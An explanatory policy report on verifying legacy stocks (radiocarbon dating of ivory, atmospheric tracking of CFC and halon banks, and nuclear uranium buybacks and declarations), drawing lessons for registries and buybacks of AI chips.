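The result depends on which part of the tusk the laboratory samples. New ivory forms around the pulp cavity at the base, so a sample from there dates the elephant's death, while ivory at the tip is much older. Tusks grew about 5 centimeters a year in two female elephants that researchers measured. At that rate, ivory a meter from the base would have formed some 20 years before death. If the elephant was killed in 2005, a carving made from that ivory would date to about 1985 and pass as pre-ban.

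The method is also becoming harder to use on antiques. If the line continued, F fell to 1 in about 2021, so a single sample of new ivory could now look like ivory from before the nuclear tests. A second sample from a different layer should help, because the level changes noticeably from one layer of new ivory to the next.

### Tests of seized tusks

Cerling and colleagues dated 231 tusks from 14 seizures made between 2002 and 2014. About 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure, and only one came from an elephant that had been dead for more than six years. These shipments clearly did not come from old stockpiles.

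The sample included only seizures of at least half a ton, from governments that agreed to provide ivory. It can't show the age of ivory in shops or in shipments that customs officers missed. Ivory stolen a few tusks at a time from a government store would also be unlikely to appear in it.

A later study, *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles* (Cerling, Brown and colleagues, 2022), did find stolen stock in one of four seizures from 2017 to 2019. The other three contained only recent ivory. In the fourth, from Uganda, nine of the 11 tusks tested came from elephants that had died more than 30 years earlier. Some had inventory marks from a stockpile in Burundi that officials had listed and sealed in 1989. The researchers chose equal numbers of marked and unmarked tusks, so nine out of 11 is not an estimate of the share of old ivory in the whole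 shipment.

All nine elephants had died between 1985 and 1988. CITES representatives had concluded that most of the 84 tons in the stockpile was old, but these dates suggest that a significant part may have come from elephants killed shortly before the inventory. Registration may therefore have given new ivory official status. Even so, the marks let investigators trace the tusks to a particular store three decades later.

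### Tests of ivory bought in Europe

In 2018 the campaign group Avaaz published the results of Oxford University dating tests on 109 ivory pieces bought in ten European countries. Avaaz's partner chose the pieces for variety, according to Earth League International's *Illegal Ivory Trade in Europe* (2018). *Wildlife Crime Prevention*, a page by the animal welfare group IFAW, reports that 75% of the pieces broke EU law because sellers passed off newer ivory as antique, and that 19% came from elephants alive after 1990.

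The smaller figure, about 21 of the 109 pieces, is the better evidence of recent killing because those pieces must have come from elephants that died after the ban began. A dealer who sells a carving from 1970 as an antique from 1930 commits fraud, but the elephant may have died before the ban. More of the pieces could have come from elephants that died after the ban, because the tests show when the ivory grew, not when the elephant died.

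Neither percentage describes the European market as a whole. Suppose that 30% of the ivory from small online sellers is recent, compared with 5% from established dealers. In a sample drawn equally from the two groups, 17.5% would be recent. But if established dealers made 90% of sales, the true share would be 7.5%. The tests do prove that buyers could find illegal ivory in the legal market without much trouble.

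The European Commission had previously said it lacked evidence that existing laws were failing to stop the illegal trade. After meeting Avaaz, environment commissioner Karmenu Vella called the study a "very helpful contribution", according to Daily Sabah's *Illegal ivory being sold widely throughout Europe* (2018).

CINOA, an international federation of art and antiques dealers, argues that overstating the trade's link with poaching discredits museums and dealers who follow the rules. The federation cites 1,662 seizures in the United Kingdom from 2008 to 2025, totaling 2,866 kilograms. That averages under 2 kilograms per seizure, which looks more like trade in small carvings than smuggling of whole tusks. But seizure figures cover only what officers found, and officers may never seize a carving that passes as an antique.

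### Did the 2008 stockpile sale increase poaching?

In July 2008 CITES approved a sale of stockpiled ivory from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. China bought 62 tons and Japan 45. Supporters expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers. Opponents feared that it would help sellers pass off illegal ivory as legal and make buying ivory more acceptable.

Hsiang and Sekar tested this with records of dead elephants from 77 sites in Africa and Asia. For each site they calculated the share of carcasses that poachers had killed. This share was 34% on average before 2008, and they estimated that it jumped by 13 percentage points that year. To convert the jump into a change in poaching, they used:

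poached = share × other deaths ÷ (1 − share)

The number of poached elephants per site rises by about 66%, from 7.0 in 2007 to 11.6 in 2008, given 13.57 and 13.09 other deaths per site in those years.

The advisers to the CITES monitoring programs rejected this result in *A statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They argued that poaching had been rising gradually since 2006, and that the jump disappears if the analysis gives more weight to sites with more carcasses. They also suggested other possible causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and a moratorium on further sales.

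Hsiang and Sekar (2016) replied in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species* that shipping costs fell in 2009 and CITES agreed to the moratorium in 2007, so neither matched the timing of the 2008 jump. Chinese sales of gold, jewelry and diamonds showed no similar jump. Hsiang and Sekar later revised the original paper to give more weight to sites with more carcasses on average, and still found a 13-point jump.

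In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma found the jump only at small sites, where one judgment can greatly change the result. If rangers attribute one of a site's three carcasses to poachers, reclassifying a second doubles the measured share. Of the nearly 1,000 carcasses found in 2008, reclassifying seven at the smallest sites made the jump statistically insignificant. The researchers also found no marked change in ivory prices that year, but this is weaker evidence, because cheaper smuggling would push prices down while higher demand pushed them up.

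The timing also weakens the claim that the sale caused the jump. The public data are annual, so the 2008 figures include half a year before the announcement. The ivory reached Asia only in early 2009, so it could not have disguised illegal ivory in 2008, although poachers may have acted in anticipation. Hsiang and Sekar asked for monthly figures, but CITES refused because of its agreements with the countries that collect the data. The sale may have encouraged poaching, but this result is weak evidence that it did, because it depends so heavily on how researchers weight a few small sites.

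### Closing markets and registering the exceptions

In 2016 CITES members recommended closing any domestic market that contributes to poaching or illegal trade. China ended most legal sales at the end of 2017. Hong Kong gave dealers until the end of 2021 to sell their stock and refused to compensate them, partly because officials feared that payments would attract more smuggled ivory. Australia still has no domestic ban, and *More than $1 million in elephant ivory advertised online in Australia* (2026) found that most of the ivory listings it studied showed no proof of legality.

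The UK's Ivory Act of 2018 bans most ivory sales but lets owners register exempt items individually. Antiques dealers challenged it in court and lost, but the case helped delay the ban until June 2022. *Ivory Act 2018* (2025), a review by the UK environment department (Defra), gives the conditions and results for the four standard exemptions.

| Exemption | Made before | Other condition | Share of registrations |
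|---|---|---|---|
| Items with little ivory | March 3, 1947 | under 10% ivory | 53% |
| Portrait miniatures | 1918 | at most 320 square centimeters | 31% |
| Musical instruments | 1975 | under 20% ivory | 15% |
| Sales to accredited museums | no limit | none | 1% |

Registration costs £20. Once the owner confirms that, as far as they know, the item qualifies, the owner receives a number and can sell at once. Items made before 1918 that have outstanding artistic or historical value need a £250 certificate, which the government issues only after a museum expert has assessed them.

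Owners had made more than 22,000 registrations by the end of April 2025. Nobody can calculate a coverage rate from this number, because people may keep, inherit or give away ivory without registering it.

Defra considers compliance high. The regulator, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, checked every registration in 2022 and 2023 and about a quarter from 2024, and canceled about 2% in all. That figure includes only the mistakes the agency caught. A plausible but false claim that a box dates from 1940 could easily pass, since owners do not have to submit a radiocarbon test. Defra acknowledges reports of dealers at antiques fairs who don't know the rules or ignore them.

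The agency had sent about 42 formal letters but imposed no civil penalties by the end of October 2025, and Defra knew of at least two criminal convictions. The government had promised to publish a report if the agency imposed any penalties. It began publishing annual reports in June 2026, according to *Ivory Act 2018 enforcement and civil sanctions* (2022), so the agency may have started imposing penalties.

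### False dates and false papers for chips

A seller would find it much harder to lie about the age of a chip than the age of ivory. Nobody can pass off an H100 as stock from 2020, two years before the model went on sale. For a model that stays on sale for years, the manufacturer's production records should date each chip by its serial number, far more precisely than a radiocarbon test could.

The date of sale is easier to fake. If a rule exempted chips sold before January 2027, a distributor could sell a chip made in 2025 in March 2027 and backdate the invoice. The serial number would not show that the invoice was false. An exemption based on the production date would prevent this, but it would also exempt unsold inventory. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, one month's worth of inventory would be about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

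Chip dealers could also reuse registrations, as ivory dealers did with China's ivory cards. A company might secretly sell an exempt H100 and assign its serial number to a smuggled one. A signed reply from the chip would expose the swap, but Nvidia's software can't verify A100s, so inspectors would have to rely more on labels and paperwork for those.

Even a genuine serial number and production date would not prove that the owner acquired the chip legally. An H100 made in 2023 could be old enough for an exemption and still have reached its owner through a smuggler.

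## Ozone-depleting chemicals in old equipment: atmospheric measurements

Nobody has a list of every old refrigerator and fire extinguisher that contains ozone-depleting chemicals, but the chemicals eventually leak into the air, where scientists can measure the total. Ivory is almost the opposite case, because scientists can date a single carving but can't measure how much ivory people own.

### What the Montreal Protocol left alone

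Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. They release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989, restricted the production and consumption of CFCs and similar chemicals. Countries agreed to end nearly all production of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, by 2010.

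The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so leaks from a refrigerator filled in 1985 don't count against a country's limit. Scientists call the chemicals still inside old equipment a bank. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* describes leaks from banks as a major gap in the treaty's strategy.

The banks became more important as the phase-out proceeded. In the 1970s most CFCs escaped soon after production because companies used them mainly in sprays and solvents, but those uses ended first. By the 1990s up to 90% of new CFC-11 and CFC-12 was going into banks, according to *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020).

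### How a bank changes

A simple balance describes any bank:

next year's bank = this year's bank + new filling − leakage − destruction

Suppose a country has 1,000 metric tons of a chemical in old equipment, and 10% of it leaks each year. Factories add a final 100 tons in the first year. Starting in the third year, the government collects and destroys 50 tons a year.

| Year | Bank at start | New filling | Leakage | Destruction | Bank at end |
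|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 900 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 760 |
| 4 | 760 | 0 | 76 | 50 | 634 |

Over the four years, 366 tons leak and the government destroys only 100.

Real leak rates depend on the equipment. *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that sprays and similar products empty within two years, while many refrigeration systems lose 10% to 20% of their contents a year and some foams lose as little as 2%. After 20 years, a system that leaks 15% a year has 4% of its original contents left, while a foam that leaks 2% a year has 67%.

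### Estimating banks from the air

Early UN assessments estimated each bank by subtracting total emissions from total reported production. This works badly because the bank is a small difference between two large numbers. If factories reported making 10 million tons and 9 million escaped, the estimated bank is 1 million tons. If they actually made 5% more than they reported, the bank is 1.5 million tons, which is 50% larger. Lickley and colleagues found almost exactly this sensitivity for CFC-11.

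The emissions figure is also uncertain, because air measurements show how much of a gas is present and scientists have to work out how much entered. The 2020 study uses this formula:

emissions = A × (C₂ − C₁ × e^(−1/L))

C₁ and C₂ are the concentrations in two successive years, L is the gas's atmospheric lifetime in years, and A converts concentrations into tons. If the concentration stays level, emissions must replace what the atmosphere destroys, which is 2.2% of the gas each year if the lifetime is 45 years and 1.6% if it is 63 years. The shorter lifetime implies almost 40% more emissions from the same measurements. The calculated CFC-11 bank was empty by 2010 with the 45-year lifetime but still held nearly 1 million tons with the 63-year lifetime.

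A second method is to count equipment and multiply by leak rates. Industry inventories that used this method produced much larger estimates of banks than the early UN assessments did, but they relied on companies' reports of sales and production.

Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. They started with plausible ranges for production and leak rates, simulated many possible histories of each chemical, and gave the most weight to those that best matched atmospheric measurements. The 2022 study began with a million simulated histories for each of ten chemicals.

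The resulting banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were even larger than the industry inventories, partly because companies and governments had apparently underreported production. The 2020 study put total CFC-11 production about 13% above the figures in earlier assessments. It also found that a substantial bank of CFC-12 probably remained, although the UN's 2018 assessment had treated that bank as exhausted. In the 2022 study, the gap between estimated and reported production ranged from 9% for CFC-12 to 50% for halon 1211, a firefighting chemical whose atmospheric lifetime is especially uncertain. Some of the gap may be leakage inside chemical plants, which reported totals exclude.

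The leaks delay the ozone layer's recovery and add to global warming. The 2020 study projected that chlorine and similar chemicals over Antarctica would return to their 1980 level in 2080 if the banks were left in place, and in 2074 if governments had destroyed them all in 2020. Destroying them would also have prevented greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to about 9 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2100, more than the European Union's pledged reductions for 2019 to 2030.

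Acting in 2000 would have brought the date forward to 2067 and prevented another 25 billion tons. Nearly three-quarters of the possible climate benefit had therefore been lost by 2020. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of destroying the banks, because the scenario also assumes no emissions from CFCs produced after 2000. Nor could all of the banks have been destroyed, since much of the CFC-11 is in foam in the walls of buildings, where the foam still saves energy.

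### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The increase was around 10,000 tons a year.

The bank of chemicals in old equipment shrinks as it leaks if nobody refills it, so its emissions should fall over time. This counts against old equipment as the explanation for rising emissions, though it was the obvious one. Suppose a bank of 1.5 million tons leaks 4% a year. It emits 60,000 tons in the first year and about 49,000 five years later. If measured emissions rise to 70,000 tons over that period, 21,000 tons are unexplained, about twice the measured increase. The bank could account for all 70,000 tons only if its leak rate had risen from 4% to 5.7%.

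The 2020 study tested this across its full range of plausible leak rates. Leaks from banks could explain CFC-11 emissions through 2012 but not the later increase. Unreported production fit the measurements better.

In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 levels spiked when air arrived from that region. Investigators had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. China stepped up its inspections, and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

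The measurements revealed the new production late and only in part. Montzka's paper appeared about six years after the increase began. Lickley and colleagues estimated that only about 20% of the new CFC-11 had escaped and the rest was still in foam, so each 10,000 tons in the air implied about 50,000 tons of production. The illegal production added roughly 140,000 tons to the bank, which will leak for decades.

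Separating leakage from new production is harder for other chemicals. In the 2020 study, banks could explain CFC-12 emissions. But in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) estimated the gases' lifetimes together instead of assuming them, and got a shorter lifetime for CFC-12. Their estimates left 18,300 tons of CFC-12 emissions and 23,200 tons of CFC-11 emissions a year from 2014 to 2016 that banks could not explain. Because this finding depends so much on the assumed lifetime, it is weak evidence of illegal production. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded from air measurements that China had phased out CFC-12.

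Emissions can also come from lawful uses. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected very little to escape. Reimann and colleagues (2026) projected that about 3.6% would escape, seven times the earlier estimate of 0.5%, which could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

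For example, factories used about 131,000 tons of CFC-113 as an ingredient in 2014. A leak rate of 0.5% would release about 700 tons, but the 2020 study calculated emissions of about 7,300 tons a year. A leak rate of 3.6% would release 4,700 tons, nearly two-thirds of the calculated emissions. The 3.6% is an average over many chemicals, so the true rate for CFC-113 could be quite different.

### Halon kept for aircraft

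Halon 1301 puts out fires without leaving a residue, but it is very harmful to ozone. Rich countries stopped producing halons in 1994 and developing countries by 2010. Airlines, armed forces, oil companies and nuclear plants still needed halon, so governments let them keep using the existing stock. Companies that no longer need their halon can sell it to recyclers, who clean it and supply it to these users.

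The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has repeatedly estimated when this supply will run out. The latest figures are in its *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

| Estimate | Total halon 1301 (tons) | Available for resale (tons) | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
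| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

From 2015 to 2022, the total supply fell by 18%, but the part available for sale fell by half. When a fire or false alarm empties an aircraft's system, the airline refills it from the supply for sale. The amount in aircraft therefore stays about the same, and nearly all the loss comes out of the supply for sale.

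Analysts predicted that shipbreaking could yield 200 to 300 tons of halon a year, but Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tons over three years. TEAP found that the cylinders are often gone before a ship reaches the breaking yard. Shipowners remove them as spares for other vessels, thieves steal them to resell, and some ports require their removal. A chip program that registered old servers when data centers retired them could have the same problem, because the most valuable hardware might be gone by then.

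No replacement for halon is in service yet in aircraft engines and cargo holds. The UN's aviation body has encouraged governments to consider asking for an essential-use exemption, which could allow new production. Halon in a sealed cylinder is still useful after 30 years, but chips become obsolete too quickly to make a good reserve.

### New CFCs sold as recycled

Under the Montreal Protocol, imports of recycled CFCs do not count toward a country's consumption limit. The rule was meant to help people maintain old equipment without new production. It also made it easy for smugglers to pass off new CFCs as recycled in the 1990s, when rich countries had stopped making CFCs but Russia and many developing countries had not.

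Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and a tax on new CFCs made legal supplies expensive. Traders bought cheap new CFCs abroad, labeled them as recycled and shipped them to the United States and Europe, by most accounts in thousands of tons a year. Well-cleaned recycled CFC-12 is chemically the same as new, so laboratory tests could not reliably tell them apart. The EPA began requiring importers to get approval for each shipment of used CFCs and to document the equipment it came from.

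Atmospheric measurements did little to expose CFC smuggling. Much of the smuggled CFC was made lawfully and already counted in global production figures, and the crime was moving it to a country where it was banned. Similarly, Nvidia reports revenue from chips that are later smuggled as ordinary sales, so checking the worldwide total can reveal secret production but not diversion.

The Ozone Secretariat reported that countries meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed better licensing and other measures against illegal trade but could not agree on a decision.

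### Paying for collection and destruction

Because owners may lawfully let old equipment leak, governments and carbon markets have tried paying for collection. The treaty's Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries draw up inventories of used or unwanted chemicals and plan how to collect them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At the Kigali meeting, countries also approved a new destruction method that uses steam and a very hot electric arc. In tests, it destroyed more than 99.99% of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

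Carbon credits can make destroying ozone-depleting chemicals profitable. According to the 2020 study, a ton of CFC-12 has the warming effect of about 10,200 tons of carbon dioxide. At a hypothetical price of $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, destroying a ton of CFC-12 would earn $51,000. That payment could tempt someone to produce CFC-12 just to destroy it, so buyers of credits need proof that the chemical came from old equipment.

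Credits can also lead owners to destroy chemicals that others still need. In 2025, countries expressed concern that owners were destroying halon 1301 for credits while airlines were running short of it. In December 2025, the carbon registry Verra extended its rules to another group of firefighting chemicals, and TEAP's fire experts worry that this will lead owners to destroy supplies that companies could reuse.

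Refrigerators are the easiest equipment to collect. TEAP expects that by 2040 most of the remaining HCFC-141b, a replacement for CFC-11, will be in spray foam and building panels, which are expensive to remove before demolition. The 2020 study suggests that burying old foam carefully instead of shredding it would let soil break down some of the chemical.

### How well the outside check works now

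The model of halon 1301 emissions in TEAP's 2026 report uses no air measurements, but its estimates still agree well with emissions that scientists calculate from those measurements, now through 2024. A similar model for HCFC-141b followed the measured trend until 2017, then diverged. Either somebody is emitting the chemical from a source that doesn't appear in production reports, or the model has a flaw that didn't show in earlier data.

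The full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year, will update the trends in these chemicals. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track long-term ozone recovery is disappearing. Rigby's team could trace CFC-11 to eastern China because there were stations downwind. Many developing regions have no such stations, and the countries at Kigali could not agree on how to set up more.

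### What chips have instead of an atmosphere

AI chips don't leak anything that mixes into the world's air, so a regulator would have to combine several weaker checks on what owners declare. Sales records are the closest equivalent of production reports, but subtracting declared chips from chips sold has the same weakness as the early CFC estimates, because a small error in the total can be a large error in the difference. If a country's sales records show 1 million H100-equivalents, accurate to within 5%, and owners declare 950,000, then about 50,000 are missing, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to 100,000.

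Electricity use can help check a declaration at a known site. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, an H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, so a data center that declares 5,000 of them should draw about 6.5 megawatts. If it draws 13 megawatts, it may have twice as many chips as it declared, or it may also be running many ordinary servers. This check would miss chips that are switched off, much as atmospheric measurements miss CFC-11 that is still sealed in foam.

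Satellite photos can reveal very large undeclared data centers, but a hundred smuggled eight-chip servers would draw only about one megawatt, as much as a large office building can use.

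## Nuclear material: case reports on purchases, removals and first declarations

Weapons uranium, like AI chips, leaves no trace in the air that would help locate it. It gives off little radiation, and the amount in a typical warhead takes up less space than a two-liter bottle. Governments that wanted to find or remove it have therefore relied mostly on what its owners told them. The evidence on these efforts consists of case reports, detailed accounts of single deals and inspections.

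Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors contains 4% to 5%, and uranium for weapons about 90%. Uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched.

### Buying uranium from Russian warheads

In February 1993, Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium over 20 years. The uranium came from dismantled weapons and was enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia would dilute it into reactor fuel before shipping it, and American power companies would use the fuel.

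Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, a State Department adviser's history of the deal, gives the recipe for a typical year. Russia mixed 30 tons of 90% uranium with 885 tons of 1.5% uranium to make 915 tons of fuel:

(30 × 90% + 885 × 1.5%) ÷ 915 = 4.4%

Natural uranium would have been cheaper to mix in but would have left too much of two unwanted isotopes in the fuel. Making the uranium used instead, enriched to 1.5%, took almost three-quarters as much enrichment work as making the fuel from scratch, so the process made economic sense only as a way to get rid of weapons material.

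The United States and Russia expected Russia to earn about $12 billion from the deal. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of US-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013) reports that the US energy secretary put Russia's total revenue at about $17 billion. That is $34,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium, or about $850,000 per warhead.

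Fuel customers paid for most of this, but by Timbie's account the U.S. government also bought about half a billion dollars' worth of natural uranium to save the deal. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, therefore exaggerates when it says the fuel came "at no net cost to the U.S. taxpayer".

The deal covered 500 tons of highly enriched uranium that Russia had decided its military did not need. That was about 40% of the Soviet stockpile, based on Western estimates of about 1,200 tons cited by the Russian nuclear specialists Pavlov and Rybachenkov in *Looking Back*. Russia later refused to extend the deal because it wanted the remaining surplus for its own nuclear industry. The United States therefore got the uranium that Russia valued least, as economic models of buybacks predict.

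### Why deliveries stopped

Russia did not receive the full price at first. Power companies usually buy natural uranium from a mine and pay another company to enrich it. The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), filled its customers' orders with finished Russian fuel, so it did not need the natural uranium they had sent for enrichment.

USEC paid Russia promptly for the enrichment, which made up about two-thirds of the fuel's value. It owed the other third only when it used or sold the leftover natural uranium, which now counted as Russia's. But USEC had no use for this uranium, and a trade agreement kept Russian natural uranium off the American market. American producers had complained that Soviet uranium undercut their prices by as much as 70%.

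In 1996, Congress created a growing sales quota for the leftover uranium, and in June 1998 three Western companies tentatively agreed to buy most of it. They backed out within a month, after learning that USEC planned to sell a large stock of its own, which would push prices down. Russia suspended deliveries from August 1998 to March 1999, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999).

To restart them, the US government paid $325 million for two years' worth of the leftover uranium and agreed to keep it off the market for ten years. The Western companies got an option to buy most of the later uranium, and Russia could take back whatever they did not buy.

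Pavlov and Rybachenkov blame the 1996 law for the dispute and say the United States had originally agreed to pay in full. Timbie says the problem began with the first deliveries in 1995, because the contract postponed part of the payment. Both accounts come from former or serving officials with a side to defend, but Timbie explains the contract in much more detail.

Later pricing problems could also affect a chip purchase. From 1997 to 2001 the contract price of enrichment rose with inflation while the market price fell, so USEC asked the government for compensation. It dropped the request after officials began interviewing possible replacements for USEC. From 2003 the contract price followed a market index averaged over three years. Chip prices change faster, so a long contract at a fixed price would be even riskier.

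In May 2000 Russia stopped shipments again because a Swiss company that claimed Russia owed it money was trying to seize the payments and the uranium. President Clinton blocked the seizure with an executive order. Many AI cloud companies have borrowed against their chips, so a government that bought those chips would also have to deal with lenders' claims.

### Checking that the fuel came from weapons uranium

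The United States had no reason to pay for fuel that Russia had newly enriched from ordinary uranium. But about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 left Russia before monitoring began at the plants that produced it. GAO says American officials chose to accept this because they wanted the material out of Russia quickly.

In October 1996, Russia agreed to stronger monitoring in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. American monitors could then watch more of the process and use their own instruments to test for weapons-grade uranium. Engineers later attached sensors to the pipes where the two kinds of uranium flowed together, which gave a continuous record of the mixing. Installing the first set took two years longer than planned.

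In at least one case, in 1997, the monitors found that a cylinder of fuel did not meet the agreement's requirements, and the United States refused to accept it as part of the deal. USEC later bought the cylinder under a separate contract.

Monitors never got access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart, and the pipe sensors could not show whether the uranium had come from a weapon. This uncertainty was fairly harmless because any highly enriched uranium is dangerous, and analysts believed that Russia had stopped making it for weapons in 1988. It would be a bigger problem for a chip buyback that could not tell old chips from newly bought ones, because factories are still making chips. Unlike uranium, however, chips have serial numbers, which could help buyers tell them apart.

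### Project Sapphire

The 1994 removal of uranium from Kazakhstan was much smaller and faster. The uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine program and sat in the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Kazakh officials found it in 1992 while taking stock of what the Soviet Union had left behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995).

In September 1993 the plant's director told Andy Weber, an American diplomat, that he had uranium but did not say how much, according to *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022). Weber recalls in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons Grade Uranium* that he spent many months building trust before he got useful details. That December, a messenger brought him a note: "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." Washington then did nothing for a month. An American expert took samples in March 1994, and tests confirmed the enrichment level.

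American officials considered paying for better security at the plant, but Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, and the Americans would never have been sure the uranium was safe. They also had to consult Russia, because it might have claimed the uranium and the planes had to cross its airspace. A junior Russian official asked for a share of the money, but Russia's leaders did not want the material.

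DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, an internal military review, describes how a team of 31 moved the uranium from 1,032 containers into 448 shipping drums. They worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks. Military planes flew the drums out on November 20 and 21, after bad weather and mechanical problems had delayed the flights for days. The review praises the team's technical skill but criticizes members for discussing classified details at their hotel, where foreigners could overhear them.

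William Potter, a nonproliferation scholar, wrote in Transitions that the team removed more highly enriched uranium from the plant than its declared inventory listed. The plant had volunteered the uranium, so even a cooperative owner can get a declaration wrong. A chip registry should let owners correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

Neither government has confirmed the price. A Pentagon source told Time's *Arms Control* that Kazakhstan would get about $100 million in cash and other aid, while RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* puts the payment in the tens of millions. For 600 kilograms, $100 million is about $167,000 per kilogram, five times the rate Russia received. At $20 million, the rate would be about the same as Russia's. A high price could encourage other owners to hold out for more.

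Kassenova says the operation succeeded because Kazakhstan had decided to give up nuclear weapons, Russia was not interested, the Americans were willing to improvise, and the Kazakh and American governments trusted each other. These conditions would be hard to reproduce with a chip smuggler. Kazakhstan also wanted to sell, and it later told the Americans about other dangerous material. In 2026 it offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant.

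### Replacement fuel for research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes. Starting in the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied many of them with highly enriched uranium fuel. The Arms Control Association's *Global Cleanout* cites a 2004 US count of 128 research reactors and related sites with at least 20 kilograms of this uranium. It estimates that civilian reactors on land accounted for 50 to 100 tons, enough for at least 1,000 simple bombs.

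The operators of these reactors need neutrons, and many reactors can produce enough with low-enriched fuel. The United States began developing replacement fuels in 1978. In 1996 it offered to take back used fuel it had supplied if operators agreed to switch to low-enriched fuel where a suitable one existed. It charged richer countries a fee and covered the cost for poorer ones.

The return offer was valuable because used fuel is expensive to store and dispose of. When an earlier American policy of accepting highly enriched fuel lapsed in 1988, operators lost one of their main reasons to convert. Old chips do not impose a similar storage and disposal burden, so their owners would need a stronger incentive than free removal.

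The 1996 offer covered fuel that operators had finished using by May 2006 and shipped by May 2009. In 2004 the government extended both deadlines by ten years. Some reactors still had no suitable replacement fuel, so a strict deadline would have excluded operators who could not comply. But the extension also rewarded those who had simply waited. Kyoto University later got an extension to May 2026 for one reactor, which it planned to close when the extension ended.

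The 1996 offer covered about 5 of the roughly 17 tons of highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general warned that the program would probably recover only about half of the eligible amount.

Fuel of Russian origin went back to Russia, often at American expense. In August 2002 a team removed 48 kilograms of fresh fuel from the Vinca reactor near Belgrade. The Yugoslav government also wanted help with the reactor's used fuel. US programs could not easily fund that, so the private Nuclear Threat Initiative promised $5 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) credits the group with speeding up the US government's work, which scattered offices and uncertain budgets had hampered. In May 2004 the Energy Department combined its programs for this work into one.

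By the early 2020s, the United States had helped remove or dispose of more than 7 tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from other countries, and more than 100 reactors had converted or closed. Comparing that amount with the 50 to 100 tons in civilian use would understate the result, because much of the civilian material was in the United States and Russia.

Progress was also slow within individual countries. Long after Project Sapphire, American officials were still working to convert Kazakhstan's last three reactors, according to a joint statement published by The American Presidency Project.

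Offers for two of the remaining stocks have failed. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium but suspended the arrangement in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions on it. South Africa has kept roughly 200 kilograms from its former weapons program despite American requests to give it up.

### Correct and complete declarations

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A declaration is correct if the material it lists matches what inspectors find, and complete if it lists everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by weighing and sampling the listed material. Completeness is harder to test because they have to look for material that is not on the list.

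South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after secretly building six nuclear weapons and taking them apart. Its first declaration listed the uranium but did not mention the weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed only in March 1993. To check that the declaration was complete, inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare the uranium that had gone in with what had come out.

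For example, a hypothetical plant takes in 100 tons of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. It leaves 99.5 tons of waste containing 0.30% uranium-235, or about 299 kilograms. The other 412 kilograms must be in the product, so the plant should have made about 458 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%.

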